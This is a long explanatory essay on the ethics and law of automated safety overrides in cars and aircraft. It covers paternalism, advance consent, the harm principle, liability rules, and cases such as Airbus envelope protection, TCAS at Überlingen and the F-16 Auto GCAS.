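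A car's sensors do not detect any of this directly. A skilled evasive swerve and a panicked one can both appear as a large, fast turn of the wheel. Designers therefore have to judge classes of action, by asking how often people who act that way in those circumstances mean to. Feinberg accepts even purely statistical grounds for presuming that a person does not mean to do what they are doing. Those grounds will be strong when a driver accelerates hard towards a garage wall, but weak when a driver swerves around an object that the car has failed to detect.

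### Whose aims the machine serves

A machine has access to a driver's settled aims only through what its designers built into it. Designers, not drivers or pilots, chose the earlier ratios of 2.3 and 100 between the harm of a crash and the harm of a false intervention. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, warn that bypassing drivers can leave personal decisions to engineers, manufacturers and policymakers who have neither the right nor any special competence to make them.

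It also makes little difference that a machine has no intentions, because designers make the choice. Berlin holds that only human beings can coerce someone, so a rockfall that blocks the road does not reduce the driver's political freedom. An override differs because people arranged for it to happen. *Technological Paternalism* (Hofmann, 2003) sets out Dworkin's formal definition of paternalism, which requires someone to intend to benefit a person, act against that person's wishes and limit their autonomy. With an emergency brake, the intention may belong to an engineer who finished work on the car years earlier. Hofmann argues that technology can also limit people's autonomy without anyone intending it, through the way a whole system works. For example, a cautious setting that an engineer copied from an older model could limit the autonomy of thousands of drivers.

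Berlin's warning about the "real" self applies to the claim that the machine serves the driver's real aims. He describes how philosophers divided a person into a higher, rational self and a lower self full of impulses. A ruler could then claim to know what someone's "real" self wanted, force the person to do it, and deny that this was force because the real self had agreed. Berlin calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what people would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

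Berlin objects to coercing people for their own good while pretending that no coercion took place. He does not conclude that such coercion is always wrong, and accepts that it may sometimes benefit people and even increase their freedom later. Someone who agrees can still defend hard protection for a panicking driver, but should say that it restricts the driver for a good reason, not that the driver secretly chose it.

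This warning applies less to an override that serves an aim the person really has. Almost every driver wants to avoid hitting a stationary lorry, and designers can learn this by asking drivers, without a theory of the rational self. Designers rely on more doubtful guesses when they program a car to enforce a particular gap to cyclists or to behave a certain way at a pedestrian crossing. Santoni de Sio and Fossa point out that such choices express a driver's own moral values. There may be good reasons to impose these choices, but designers cannot justify them by claiming that the driver secretly agrees.

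### Advance consent

A person can reduce the guesswork by agreeing to an override beforehand. In the usual example, from the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, then blocks their ears with wax. When he hears the song, he begs to be set free, but they row on.

The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of precommitment, which means binding oneself now to prevent a choice later. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) describes the traditional view that precommitment is a "cold" decision made to forestall "hot" ones. Advance consent to an override has the same form, because the driver agrees, while calm, that the car may brake or hold the wheel in specified circumstances. Dworkin thinks that the crew may ignore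 Ulysses when he says he has changed his mind, because he wanted to guard against changing it.

Ulysses consents only for himself, but a car's owner may agree to a setting that later applies to a relative who borrows the car or a passenger who never saw the settings menu. An airline may accept a system on behalf of pilots who could refuse it only by finding another job. Where the law requires the system in every new car, buying a car shows little about whether the buyer wants the system. In place of actual consent, Dworkin asks what protection fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own lapses. This test covers everyone, but it brings back Berlin's worry, and Dworkin admits that people may disguise a disagreement about values as one about what is rational.

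Ulysses also knows exactly what he is agreeing to. Circe has told him about the danger, and the ropes come off once the ship has passed. A driver who accepts "safety assistance" on a touchscreen has agreed to something much vaguer. Dworkin compares general consent to a blank cheque, which needs carefully defined limits. The driver's consent would be close to Ulysses's if it covered something specific, such as braking when the driver has not reacted and a crash is less than a second away, rather than a general request to "keep me safe".

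Withdrawing consent is the hardest issue to settle. If Ulysses could free himself by asking, there would be no point in tying him up, yet people sometimes change their minds because they have learned something. Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story they know because Circe predicted that he would beg, so they learn nothing new when he does. But if Ulysses had seen a rock ahead and shouted a warning, the crew would not have heard it through the wax in their ears. Hard protection has the same defect, because it shuts out a driver who has seen something the sensors missed as completely as one who is panicking.

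Advance consent to an override is most convincing when a person expects to faint, freeze or panic, because they will then have no considered judgement that conflicts with their earlier one. It is weaker when they are thinking clearly and have changed their mind because of circumstances they did not foresee. Dworkin quotes a passage in which Mill argues similarly that people deserve less deference when they make an irrevocable decision, without experience, about what will be best for them in the distant future.

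A designer can let drivers withdraw consent at any time before an emergency, by switching the system off, and restrict withdrawal only while the override lasts. Letting drivers withdraw during the override requires a signal that a clear-headed driver can give in time and a panicking one will not give by accident. Pushing harder on the wheel is quick, but frightened people also push hard. Drivers are less likely to press two buttons in sequence by accident, but doing so may take longer than the emergency lasts.

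### Four cases

The following table applies soft paternalism, Conly's argument and advance consent to four overrides made for the person's own good.

| Person overridden | Soft paternalism | Conly's argument | Advance consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unconscious pilot | Allows it | Allows it | Easy to obtain and hard to regret |
| A driver pressing the accelerator by mistake | Allows it | Allows it | Easy to obtain if the trigger is narrow |
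| A driver hitting a barrier to spare a child | Forbids it if the choice is voluntary | Gives no support, as it would defeat the driver's own goal | Few would agree to it |
| A driver speeding to hospital | Allows a warning or a brief check | Depends on whether speeding serves the driver's goal | An old agreement may not fit the circumstances |

When a combat pilot faints in a hard turn and the aircraft dives, the ground-collision system pulls it up. This overrides no choice, because the pilot is unconscious, and the pilot almost certainly wants to live. One might still object that the system acts before the pilot can decide, like the doctor in an example of Daniel Groll's that Begon discusses. The doctor fears that a patient will refuse surgery, and so operates before the patient wakes. That is paternalistic even if the patient would have agreed. But the doctor could have waited and was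 trying to avoid a refusal. Nobody can wait for the pilot to wake up, and the system's designers have no reason to expect the pilot to object.

However, the system infers that the pilot needs help from the lack of a pull-up, without detecting whether the pilot is conscious. A conscious pilot may be flying low on purpose. A control that cancels the recovery protects that pilot's right to decide, and an unconscious pilot is still protected as long as a slumped body cannot operate the control.

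A driver parked five metres from a wall means to brake but presses the accelerator. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s², it reaches the wall in about 1.8 seconds, at roughly 20 km/h. As in Feinberg's example of arsenic on the eggs, the driver is not doing what they mean to do, so cutting the engine power carries out the driver's decision. Even someone who values the right to decide badly can accept that, because the driver never decided to accelerate.

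Soft protection is a poor remedy when a driver mistakes the accelerator for the brake. It treats extra force on the pedal as a sign that the driver intends to accelerate, but this driver will press harder when the car fails to slow. Hard protection better respects the driver's choice to brake. The designer still needs to exclude similar-looking actions that are deliberate, such as accelerating hard to get off a level crossing, so the trigger should require a wall ahead as well as a hard press of the pedal.

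A child runs into the road and the driver steers towards a crash barrier, knowing what will happen. A steering system designed to protect the occupants turns the wheel back. Feinberg's list of what a reasonable person considers before taking a risk includes how likely and how serious the harm is, how likely the action is to achieve its goal, how much the goal matters to the person, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. The car may estimate the probabilities better than the driver, but it cannot determine how much the child's life matters to this driver.

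Suppose, with invented numbers, that hitting the barrier gives the driver a 5% chance of dying, while staying on course gives the child a 90% chance. A car programmed to minimize only its driver's risk of death will stay on course. A driver who gives the child's life even a tenth of the weight of their own will swerve, because a tenth of 90% is 9%, which is more than 5%. Fossa notes that some philosophers think cars that prevent their users from making such choices may be morally paternalistic. If the car turned the wheel back, it would violate the driver's autonomy in all the senses described above, by taking away a decision, defeating an aim and stopping the driver from acting on a moral principle they accept.

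The driver had perhaps one second, so the swerve might have been a reflex rather than a considered sacrifice. That uncertainty does not justify the car turning the wheel back. Feinberg allows interference only when we can presume that nobody would choose such a thing, and we cannot presume that here, since many people would endorse the swerve afterwards. The car can still help by braking hard while the driver steers, or by stopping in time to spare both of them.

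In one case, a driver is taking someone in labour to hospital in a car that will not exceed the speed limit. Feinberg, using almost the same example, says that driving at 60 mph through a 20 mph zone to reach a party on time is unreasonable, but 50 mph may be reasonable on the way to a maternity ward. Santoni de Sio and Fossa likewise question a speed control that drivers cannot override in an emergency.

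Each extra 10 mph saves less time the faster a car is already going. A five-mile journey takes 10 minutes at 30 mph, 6 minutes at 50 mph and 5 minutes at 60 mph. Going from 50 to 60 saves one minute and lengthens the braking distance by 44%. A driver in a hurry may not realize this, which lends some support to Conly's argument. But the car has minutes in which to warn the driver and ask for confirmation. Dworkin would require lawmakers to use the least restrictive alternative available, even if it is expensive, and a warning is less restrictive than a fixed limit and would cost little. If a fixed limit is justified, it is probably because speeding endangers other people.

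The driver's earlier agreement to the limiter does not settle the question either, because they may have given it without thinking of childbirth. Preferences that depend on circumstances are hard to enter in advance. Fossa gives a similar example from automated route planning, in which someone sets a car to avoid a neighbourhood they consider unsafe but would gladly cross it on an emergency trip to hospital.

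None of this counts against emergency braking on the same journey, because the brake helps the driver do what they are trying to do, whereas the speed limiter hinders it. Someone rushing to a maternity ward has every reason to want the car to stop for a lorry broken down around the next bend.

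## Risk to other people and responsibility for the result

A driver rushing to a maternity ward may accept the risk of a crash that could also injure a cyclist who never agreed to it. Paternalism, soft or hard, means interfering with people for their own good, but few overrides protect only the person at the controls. Automatic braking that spares the driver a broken leg may also save a passenger or a child at the kerb. The passenger chose to get in, though perhaps without knowing how tired the driver was, whereas people living under a flight path had no say in who flies over them.

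Mill's harm principle allows society to coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Mill would not punish people simply for being drunk, but he would punish a police officer for being drunk on duty, because that creates "a definite risk of damage" to the public. Likewise, a calm and well-informed driver who races through a village cannot appeal to the right to decide badly, because the villagers bear much of the risk.

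Mill thought that harm to others justifies interference only in some cases. He would allow someone to win a job, for example, even though this harms the other candidates. Nearly every car journey puts other people at some risk, so a rule against all risk would prohibit nearly all driving. To justify interference, the harm has to be likely and serious enough to outweigh the burden of preventing it.

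### Counting everyone's risk

Counting harm to other people can strengthen or weaken the case for an override. Under the earlier break-even rule, a car should brake when the probability of a crash exceeds F/(F + C), where F is the harm of a false intervention and C is the harm of a crash. Suppose a crash would do 10 units of harm to the driver and a false intervention would do 1. If only the driver counts, the car should brake when the probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the crash would also hurt a pedestrian just as badly, C rises to 20 and the threshold falls to about 5%. But a false intervention may also injure people in the car behind. If that raises F to 3, the threshold rises to about 13%.

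The calculation gives a pedestrian's injury the same weight as a driver's. Many people would give the pedestrian's injury more weight, because only the driver benefits from the journey.

The harm principle also limits what a car may do to save its occupants. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), an expert panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, said that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. Under this rule, a car may not swerve onto the pavement and hit a pedestrian to save its driver. The commission also said that nobody has a duty to die for others, so the driver who steers into a barrier to spare a child does more than the rule requires. A car that turned the wheel back would violate the harm principle, because it would protect its driver by endangering the child.

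### Whether manual driving could become like drunk driving

If automated cars become safe enough, the harm principle might count against driving itself. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue that driving a manual car would be wrong under four conditions:

1. Automated cars are as easy to obtain as manual ones.
2. They cost about the same.
3. They are about as effective and reliable for the journeys people want to make.
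4. They put other people at less risk.

They mean only cars that can drive themselves everywhere without human attention. Their main premise is that when two ways of doing something are equally available, and about equally effective and burdensome, people must not choose the one that is significantly more dangerous to others. A slightly stronger version, which asks people to accept a modest extra burden, explains why drunk driving is wrong. Drunk drivers could wait until they are sober or find someone else to drive, and the inconvenience doesn't excuse the extra risk. Under the four conditions, a sober person who insisted on driving would also create needless risk, and could avoid it with even less trouble.

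The comparison depends on the risk being needless, but it need not be as large as a drunk driver's. Bhargava and Berkey think that even a 5% or 10% greater risk is significant when it falls on a large population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that manual drivers kill someone else once in every 200 million kilometres. A person who drives 15,000 kilometres a year for 50 years has about a 1 in 270 chance of killing someone. Automated cars that were 10% safer would reduce that lifetime chance by only about 1 in 2,700, but among 30 million such drivers they would save about 225 lives a year. A government would find it hard to ignore a difference that a single driver may reasonably see as small.

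The fourth condition is the hardest to establish. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates that human error causes at least 90% of crashes, but automated cars would not prevent all of those crashes and would make errors of their own. Even if automated cars were 20% safer than the average driver, some careful drivers would still be safer than the cars, and the main premise would not apply to them. A law could not easily exempt these drivers, because many bad drivers also believe they are careful.

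The first condition does not hold today. Most driving automation on sale still requires the driver to supervise it continuously (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*).

One objection is that the argument applies too broadly, because many people could already reduce the risk to others by taking a bus. Bhargava and Berkey reply that buses are often slower and less flexible, so taking one may be more than a modest inconvenience. They give a similar answer for people who already own a manual car and would have to pay for a replacement.

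Another objection is that people who enjoy driving would lose that pleasure in an automated car. Bhargava and Berkey consider this a modest loss, which people could make up on private roads or racetracks. They add that nobody would excuse drunk driving because the driver enjoys drinking. Their reply is convincing if manual driving is much more dangerous, but less so if the difference is 5%, because someone who loves driving may lose a good deal and a racetrack is a poor substitute for a mountain road. The low threshold is therefore harder to defend than the comparison with drunk driving.

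### A brief override and a ban on driving

Once the four conditions hold, Bhargava and Berkey would also ban the production and sale of new manual cars for public roads. People could keep driving existing cars during a transition period, since many could not afford to replace them at once.

Bhargava and Berkey compare the ban to compulsory vaccination, because in both cases each person's protection depends partly on how many others take part. Automated cars could coordinate with one another, so their benefits should grow faster as they become more common. They cite estimates that automated cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. Each extra percentage point would save about 110 lives a year at first, and about 300 between 50% and 90%.

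An emergency override restricts people much less than a ban on human driving. It lasts for seconds, responds to signs of a particular danger and usually lets the driver carry on afterwards. A ban would be based on evidence about average risk and would apply to every journey, including those of drivers who would never have crashed.

Bhargava and Berkey's main premise supports emergency braking more directly than it supports the ban. With automatic brakes, drivers make the same journey, enjoy it just as much and put other people at less risk, provided that false interventions do not cancel out the benefit. Automatic brakes can do this before cars are able to drive themselves everywhere. Someone can therefore accept the premise, want automatic brakes in every car, and still oppose a ban because they think the loss to drivers would be more than modest.

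### Official positions on compulsory automation

The German commission also said that introducing automated collision prevention might be ethically required if this would reduce harm. But it called a legal duty to use fully automated vehicles ethically questionable if it made people submit to the demands of technology. The commission found "no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom", and said a general improvement in safety could not by itself justify such a duty. It counted the enjoyment of driving among the things people would lose.

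The commission did let the machine keep control in some emergencies. If an automated car can no longer drive safely and there is no time to hand over to the driver, the car should put itself in the least risky state it can. This rule applies to a car that is already driving itself. It does not cover when a car may take control from a person who is driving.

The commission's argument is weaker for tired drivers. It considered a car that would not start until the driver had rested after a long trip, and compared it to a robot that forces patients to take their medicine. It thought people should keep the right to decide in both cases. But patients who refuse medicine usually endanger mainly themselves, while tired drivers may kill someone else, so the harm principle gives a reason to stop the driver that does not apply to the patient.

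Later international rules have permitted full automation without requiring anyone to use it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems do not pose an unreasonable risk. The European Union requires automatic emergency braking in new cars. These rules fit the distinction between a brief override, which lawmakers may impose, and handing over the driving entirely, which they leave to individual choice.

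### The driver's duty of control

It is unfair to blame people for a result they had neither the power nor the time to change. In the earlier braking example, the driver had 0.9 seconds to start braking but needed 1.5, so the slow reaction alone is no reason for blame. But the driver also chose to travel at 100 km/h, and would have stopped within the 80 metres at 88 km/h.

Article 13 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, takes these earlier choices into account. It requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control, to be able to perform every manoeuvre required of them, and to choose a speed that lets them stop within the distance they can see ahead and short of any foreseeable obstruction. A driver who takes a blind bend too fast and hits a broken-down lorry has therefore breached this duty before the emergency begins. If a pallet falls from a bridge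 80 metres ahead, the driver may have done nothing wrong.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), officials were discussing whether modern driver assistance systems were compatible with the duty of control, since a car that brakes or steers by itself is partly outside the driver's control.

Five European governments proposed an amendment to the road traffic convention, which took effect in 2016. *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, gives the text. An assistance system is compatible with the duty of control if it meets the relevant international technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The convention can therefore allow hard protection that the driver cannot overcome, provided that the system meets the technical rules.

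A further amendment, Article 34bis, has been in force since July 2022. The convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Article 34bis treats an approved automated driving system as meeting that requirement while the system is in use. UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020) explains that the article covers only systems that carry out the whole driving task on a sustained basis, and excludes the assistance systems covered by the earlier amendment. A country does not have to admit automated vehicles just because another country allows them.

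The driver of a car that brakes automatically for two seconds therefore still has a duty of control. The amendments make the system compatible with that duty, but they do not determine who should pay if the system injures someone.

### Meaningful human control

A person in the driver's seat can have a legal duty of control without being able to affect what happens. Researchers use the term "meaningful human control" for a more demanding standard, which George and colleagues describe with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, such as a driver's wish not to hit a motorcyclist. The tracing condition requires responsibility for the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person, who may be a designer or regulator instead of the driver.

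An emergency override can respond to human reasons and leave people responsible for its actions, even if the driver cannot intervene while it lasts. Automatic brakes that stop for a child do what almost any driver would want, and the engineers who set them can answer for how they work. A car that brakes for a shadow is not responding to anyone's reasons, although responsibility for its design may still be traceable.

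George and colleagues tested drivers' sense of control in a virtual-reality simulator. Each of the 24 participants made one journey with manual steering and eight with automated steering. The car overtook slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake. On every automated journey, the system failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning.

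On four of these journeys, the driver and the automation shared control by applying force to the wheel at the same time. On the other four, they traded control. If the driver turned the wheel with more than a small force, the automation stopped steering until the driver relaxed. After each journey, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much control they had, how responsible they felt, how well the car understood them and several related matters.

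With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less force and kept a larger margin before a possible collision. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings, the data supported only this one. The researchers had also expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Drivers' ratings may therefore be a poor measure of how much control they actually have.

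Participants felt fairly responsible under both arrangements, even though the system's limitations may have reduced their ability to prevent a crash. The researchers had told them beforehand to intervene if the automation behaved unsafely, and George and colleagues suggest that this was enough for them to accept responsibility. If so, a driver's willingness to take the blame does not show that the blame is fair. Some participants said they felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a move or when they were not steering at all.

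The participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community, so other drivers may respond differently. The experiment also covered only failures in which the person was right and the machine was wrong. George and colleagues leave cases such as emergency braking, where the machine may outperform the person, to future research.

### Who is liable for an injury

In Germany, a car's keeper, usually its owner, must generally compensate people injured by its operation even if nobody was careless. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. Jannusch, David-Spickermann and colleagues note in *Surveillance and privacy* (2021) that strict liability for owners, which does not depend on fault, protects victims when it is unclear whether the person or the automation was responsible.

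Manufacturers are liable for defective products. Under EU law, the victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive covers earlier products.

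Suppose a car brakes by itself because a child has run into the road, and a van hits it from behind. The override was correct, and the car's driver and manufacturer have done nothing wrong. The Vienna Convention allows abrupt braking only where safety requires it, as it did here, and Article 13 requires the van driver to leave enough room for the car ahead to stop suddenly. The van driver, or their insurer, will normally have to pay.

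Now suppose there was no child and the car braked for a shadow. The van driver may still have been following too closely, but the car had no good reason to stop. The car's driver gave no command and is hard to fault unless they ignored a warning about a broken sensor. A fleet operator could be at fault for failing to repair the sensor. The keeper may have to compensate an injured person even if they were not at fault, and could then seek money from the manufacturer.

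A braking system can be worth having even if most of its interventions are false, so a single false intervention does not prove a defect. A court might ask whether the car braked harder or more often than people were entitled to expect. This is hard for an injured person to prove, so the new directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The German commission recommended keeping a record of whether the person or the system had control, which would help settle such disputes.

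If a car's assistance system fails to brake while the driver is looking at a phone, and a pedestrian dies, the driver is the most likely to be liable, because the system does not remove the driver's duty to watch the road. The manufacturer may share liability if the system failed to do what people could reasonably expect. Those expectations depend partly on advertising, since a company that presents its system as able to drive the car encourages people to expect more from it.

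A US case shows how a court may divide responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. In 2019, a Tesla driver in Florida was using the company's Autopilot assistance system and reached down for a dropped phone. The driver's foot was on the accelerator, and the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a woman standing beside it. In 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

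Responsibility shifts further when a car is doing all the driving. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car injures someone while legally driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who does not have to wait for a dispute about software to end. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

Aviation law offers similar protection to people who did not choose the risk. Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, an airline must compensate passengers injured in an accident on an international flight, up to a set limit, even if it was not negligent. British law generally makes an aircraft's owner liable for injuries to people on the ground without proof of negligence. The victim does not have to show whether the pilot or the automation made the mistake in either case.

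Pilots can take the blame for an automated system they could not properly supervise. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes a flight in Colorado in December 2025 on which the cabin lost pressure and an emergency system took over to land the aircraft. The system's designers had assumed that the pilots would be incapacitated, but both were conscious and chose to leave it on. The aircraft landed safely. If the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, because the pilot in command is responsible for the flight. Yet the flight manual did not mention that the system could not abandon a landing and try again.

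## Aircraft that limit or replace the pilot

The emergency system on the Colorado flight took over everything from choosing an airport to braking on the runway. Most automated protection in aircraft does much less. Airbus airliners block only commands that would stall or overload them, and most collision-avoidance systems give spoken instructions for the pilots to follow. A system on US fighters takes the controls for a few seconds to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

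### Limits on the pilot's commands

Every aircraft has a flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it can fly safely. If the nose is too high for the speed, the wings stall and no longer provide enough lift. If the pilot pulls up too hard, the load can damage the structure. Engineers measure this load in g, where 1 g is the load in level flight. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers can therefore keep the aircraft inside its envelope whatever the pilot does.

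Airbus and Boeing limit pilots in different ways, as Young, Stanton and Harris explain in *Driving automation*. Airbus chose hard protection, so in normal operation the pilot of an A320 cannot stall the aircraft or pull more than 2.5 g, even in an emergency. Boeing gave its 777 soft protection. A pilot who wants to bank beyond 35 degrees, or to keep pulling back when the aircraft is already too slow, can still do so by using more force than usual.

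Airbus's best argument for limiting the pilot is that the limits help a frightened one. If a pilot responds to a collision warning by pulling back as hard as possible, most aircraft will soon stall without more thrust. The Airbus adds all available thrust and climbs as steeply as it can without stalling, so the pilot does not have to feel for the limit while trying to avoid a crash.

Boeing's best argument for soft limits, which the pilot can override, is that damaging an aircraft is better than crashing it. Airliners have to withstand one and a half times their normal load limit without breaking, and hard limits prevent the pilot from using that reserve. Billings preferred soft limits for the same reason.

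A rough calculation shows what is at stake. An aircraft that levels out of a descent at constant speed and load loses this much height:

height lost = (v² / 9.8) × ln((n − cos θ) / (n − 1))

Here v is the speed in metres per second, θ is the angle of descent and n is the load in g. An airliner descending at 20 degrees and 150 metres per second loses about 90 metres in a 2.5 g pull-up and 55 metres in a 3.5 g pull-up. Under the hard limit it loses about 35 metres more, which could be the difference between clearing a ridge and hitting it. But the aircraft is sinking at 51 metres per second, so a pilot who hesitates for one second, for fear of stalling or breaking the aircraft, loses more height than the harder pull would save.

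Real accidents support both manufacturers. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 had an engine failure and fell more than 30,000 feet in an uncontrolled dive before the crew recovered. The recovery badly strained the aircraft but caused only a few injuries. Young and colleagues argue that hard protection would have blocked the commands that saved the aircraft. They concede that an Airbus might never have entered the dive, so the case favours soft protection only once an aircraft is far outside its envelope.

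An accident at Bilbao in February 2001 tested the Airbus design more directly. An A320 met turbulence on its approach, and the crew tried to abandon the landing and climb away. The envelope protection prevented the climb, and the aircraft hit the runway so hard that it never flew again, although nobody died. A limit on how far the pilot can raise the nose is useful at 10,000 feet but can be harmful just above the runway, where the aircraft has no height left to lose.

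Soft protection fails when a pilot overrides it by mistake. Banks, Plant and Stanton note in *Driving aviation forward* that the pilot of the Colgan flight overrode two safety systems by pulling back during a stall. The aircraft was a Bombardier turboprop, but its protection yielded to force as Boeing's does.

Even hard protection works only while the flight computers have good data. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers dropped the limit that normally prevents a stall. The crew then stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. A pilot who has learned to rely on a limit may be in more danger when it disappears than one who never had it. Young and colleagues cite reports from pilots who were surprised when protections they thought were hard did not intervene.

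Young and colleagues also counted the accidents that destroyed modern Airbus and Boeing aircraft over about 20 years. They classed nine as related to automation, six in Airbus aircraft and three in Boeings. Of the other 16, six were in Airbus aircraft and ten in Boeings. They call this a coarse comparison because it does not account for how many aircraft of each type were flying or how often they took off and landed. The count also leaves out crashes that hard limits prevented.

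The classification is questionable too. The count attributes the 1988 crash of an A320 at a Habsheim air show to automation, although the official inquiry blamed the crew. Several of the other Airbus accidents involved confusion about what the autopilot was doing, and only the Bilbao entry describes a limit that stopped the pilots from doing what they wanted. The figures are therefore weak evidence about hard limits. Banks and colleagues later reviewed the debate and found no evidence that either philosophy is superior.

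### Collision avoidance between aircraft

A pilot who exceeds a load limit mainly endangers one aircraft, but avoiding a midair collision usually involves two crews, and what is safe for one depends on what the other does. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, therefore exchanges signals between the two aircraft so that one unit calls out "climb" and the other "descend".

The collision avoidance system TCAS works only if pilots follow its instructions. On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller, while the 757's pilots followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later,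 killing all 71 people on board.

The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed, and TCAS could not account for the controller's instruction. The Tupolev's pilots had a few seconds to choose between the two instructions, without knowing which one the other crew was following. Since then, international rules have required pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so that they do not have to resolve the conflict during the emergency.

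Advice can still fail when only one crew follows it. If each crew follows its instruction 90% of the time, independently of the other, both comply in 81% of encounters, exactly one does in 18%, and neither does in 1%. One crew's compliance is often enough, because an aircraft that climbs can avoid one that stays level. But the aircraft may still collide if the crew that ignores TCAS manoeuvres in the same direction as the crew that obeys it, as happened at Überlingen.

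Having the autopilot fly the manoeuvre removes this source of error. Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that follows TCAS instructions automatically, though pilots can disconnect it. Air Force Magazine describes how the US Air Force went further with Auto ACAS, a system for fighter aircraft during training. Mid-air collisions account for 24% of the F-16s lost in operations, and they happen disproportionately when pilots practise fighting each other at close range.

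Auto ACAS links the aircraft through pods that they often already carry to record training flights. The computers continually calculate possible escape manoeuvres, exchange them and select a combination. If neither pilot has avoided the collision by the last possible moment, the computers fly the selected manoeuvres. Each aircraft has nine available: seven ways of rolling and pulling, one that pushes the nose down, and one called "maintain", which locks the controls until the danger has passed.

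Locking the controls of an aircraft that is not about to manoeuvre protects the other aircraft's escape, which depends on this one continuing on its path. A pilot who looked up and swerved could turn a near miss into a collision. The escape plan is reliable only if both aircraft follow it, and this is a stronger reason for hard protection than any doubt about one pilot's judgement.

The agreement also covers only participating aircraft. In July 2015, an F-16 on a training flight hit a civilian Cessna, killing both people in the Cessna. A Cessna carries no such pod, so a system of this kind could not have coordinated an escape with it. Engineers also had to make Auto ACAS account for the ground, so that a maneuver to avoid another aircraft would not fly the plane into a hill. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory has since combined Auto ACAS with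 the ground-collision system.

### Automatic recovery from a dive

The ground is easier to avoid than another aircraft because it is fixed and mapped. Pilots still fly working aircraft into it, usually because they have lost track of which way is up or have fainted in a hard turn. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Air Force first tried warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems and that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot could not respond to the warnings. They also went off so early that they annoyed conscious pilots, some of whom ignored them or switched them off.

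The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on F-16s in 2014. It works as follows:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. Satellite and inertial navigation then locate the aircraft on the map during the flight.
2. The computer scans the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives it a simple profile of the ground.
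3. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, including a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
4. As that path gets close to the terrain, two arrowheads move together on the pilot's display and a warning sounds.
5. When the path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

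In the third and most important step, the computer compares the ground with the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery, not its current path. A pilot diving steeply at a target spends many seconds on course to hit the ground, but is in no danger while there is still room to pull out.

For the same reason, the system measures time instead of height. By the formula given earlier, a fighter flying at 250 metres per second loses about 95 metres of height in a 5 g recovery from a 20-degree dive, but about 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. A system that always acted at 750 metres would interrupt every shallow attack, while one that always acted at 95 metres would be too late to save a pilot in a steep dive. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (2009), uses "available reaction time", which is how long the aircraft can continue before it is too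 late to recover. This single measure accounts for dive angle, speed and the aircraft's performance.

Test pilots flew at terrain and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out how late the collision avoidance system should act. They then rated their anxiety so researchers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the resulting margin the "nuisance budget". It begins when a pilot would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance and ends when even the hardest pull would only just clear the ground.

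Burns said pilots did not want to have less than about 1.5 seconds of reaction time left. Her team therefore set the system to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, when a pilot could not recover unaided but the computer still could.

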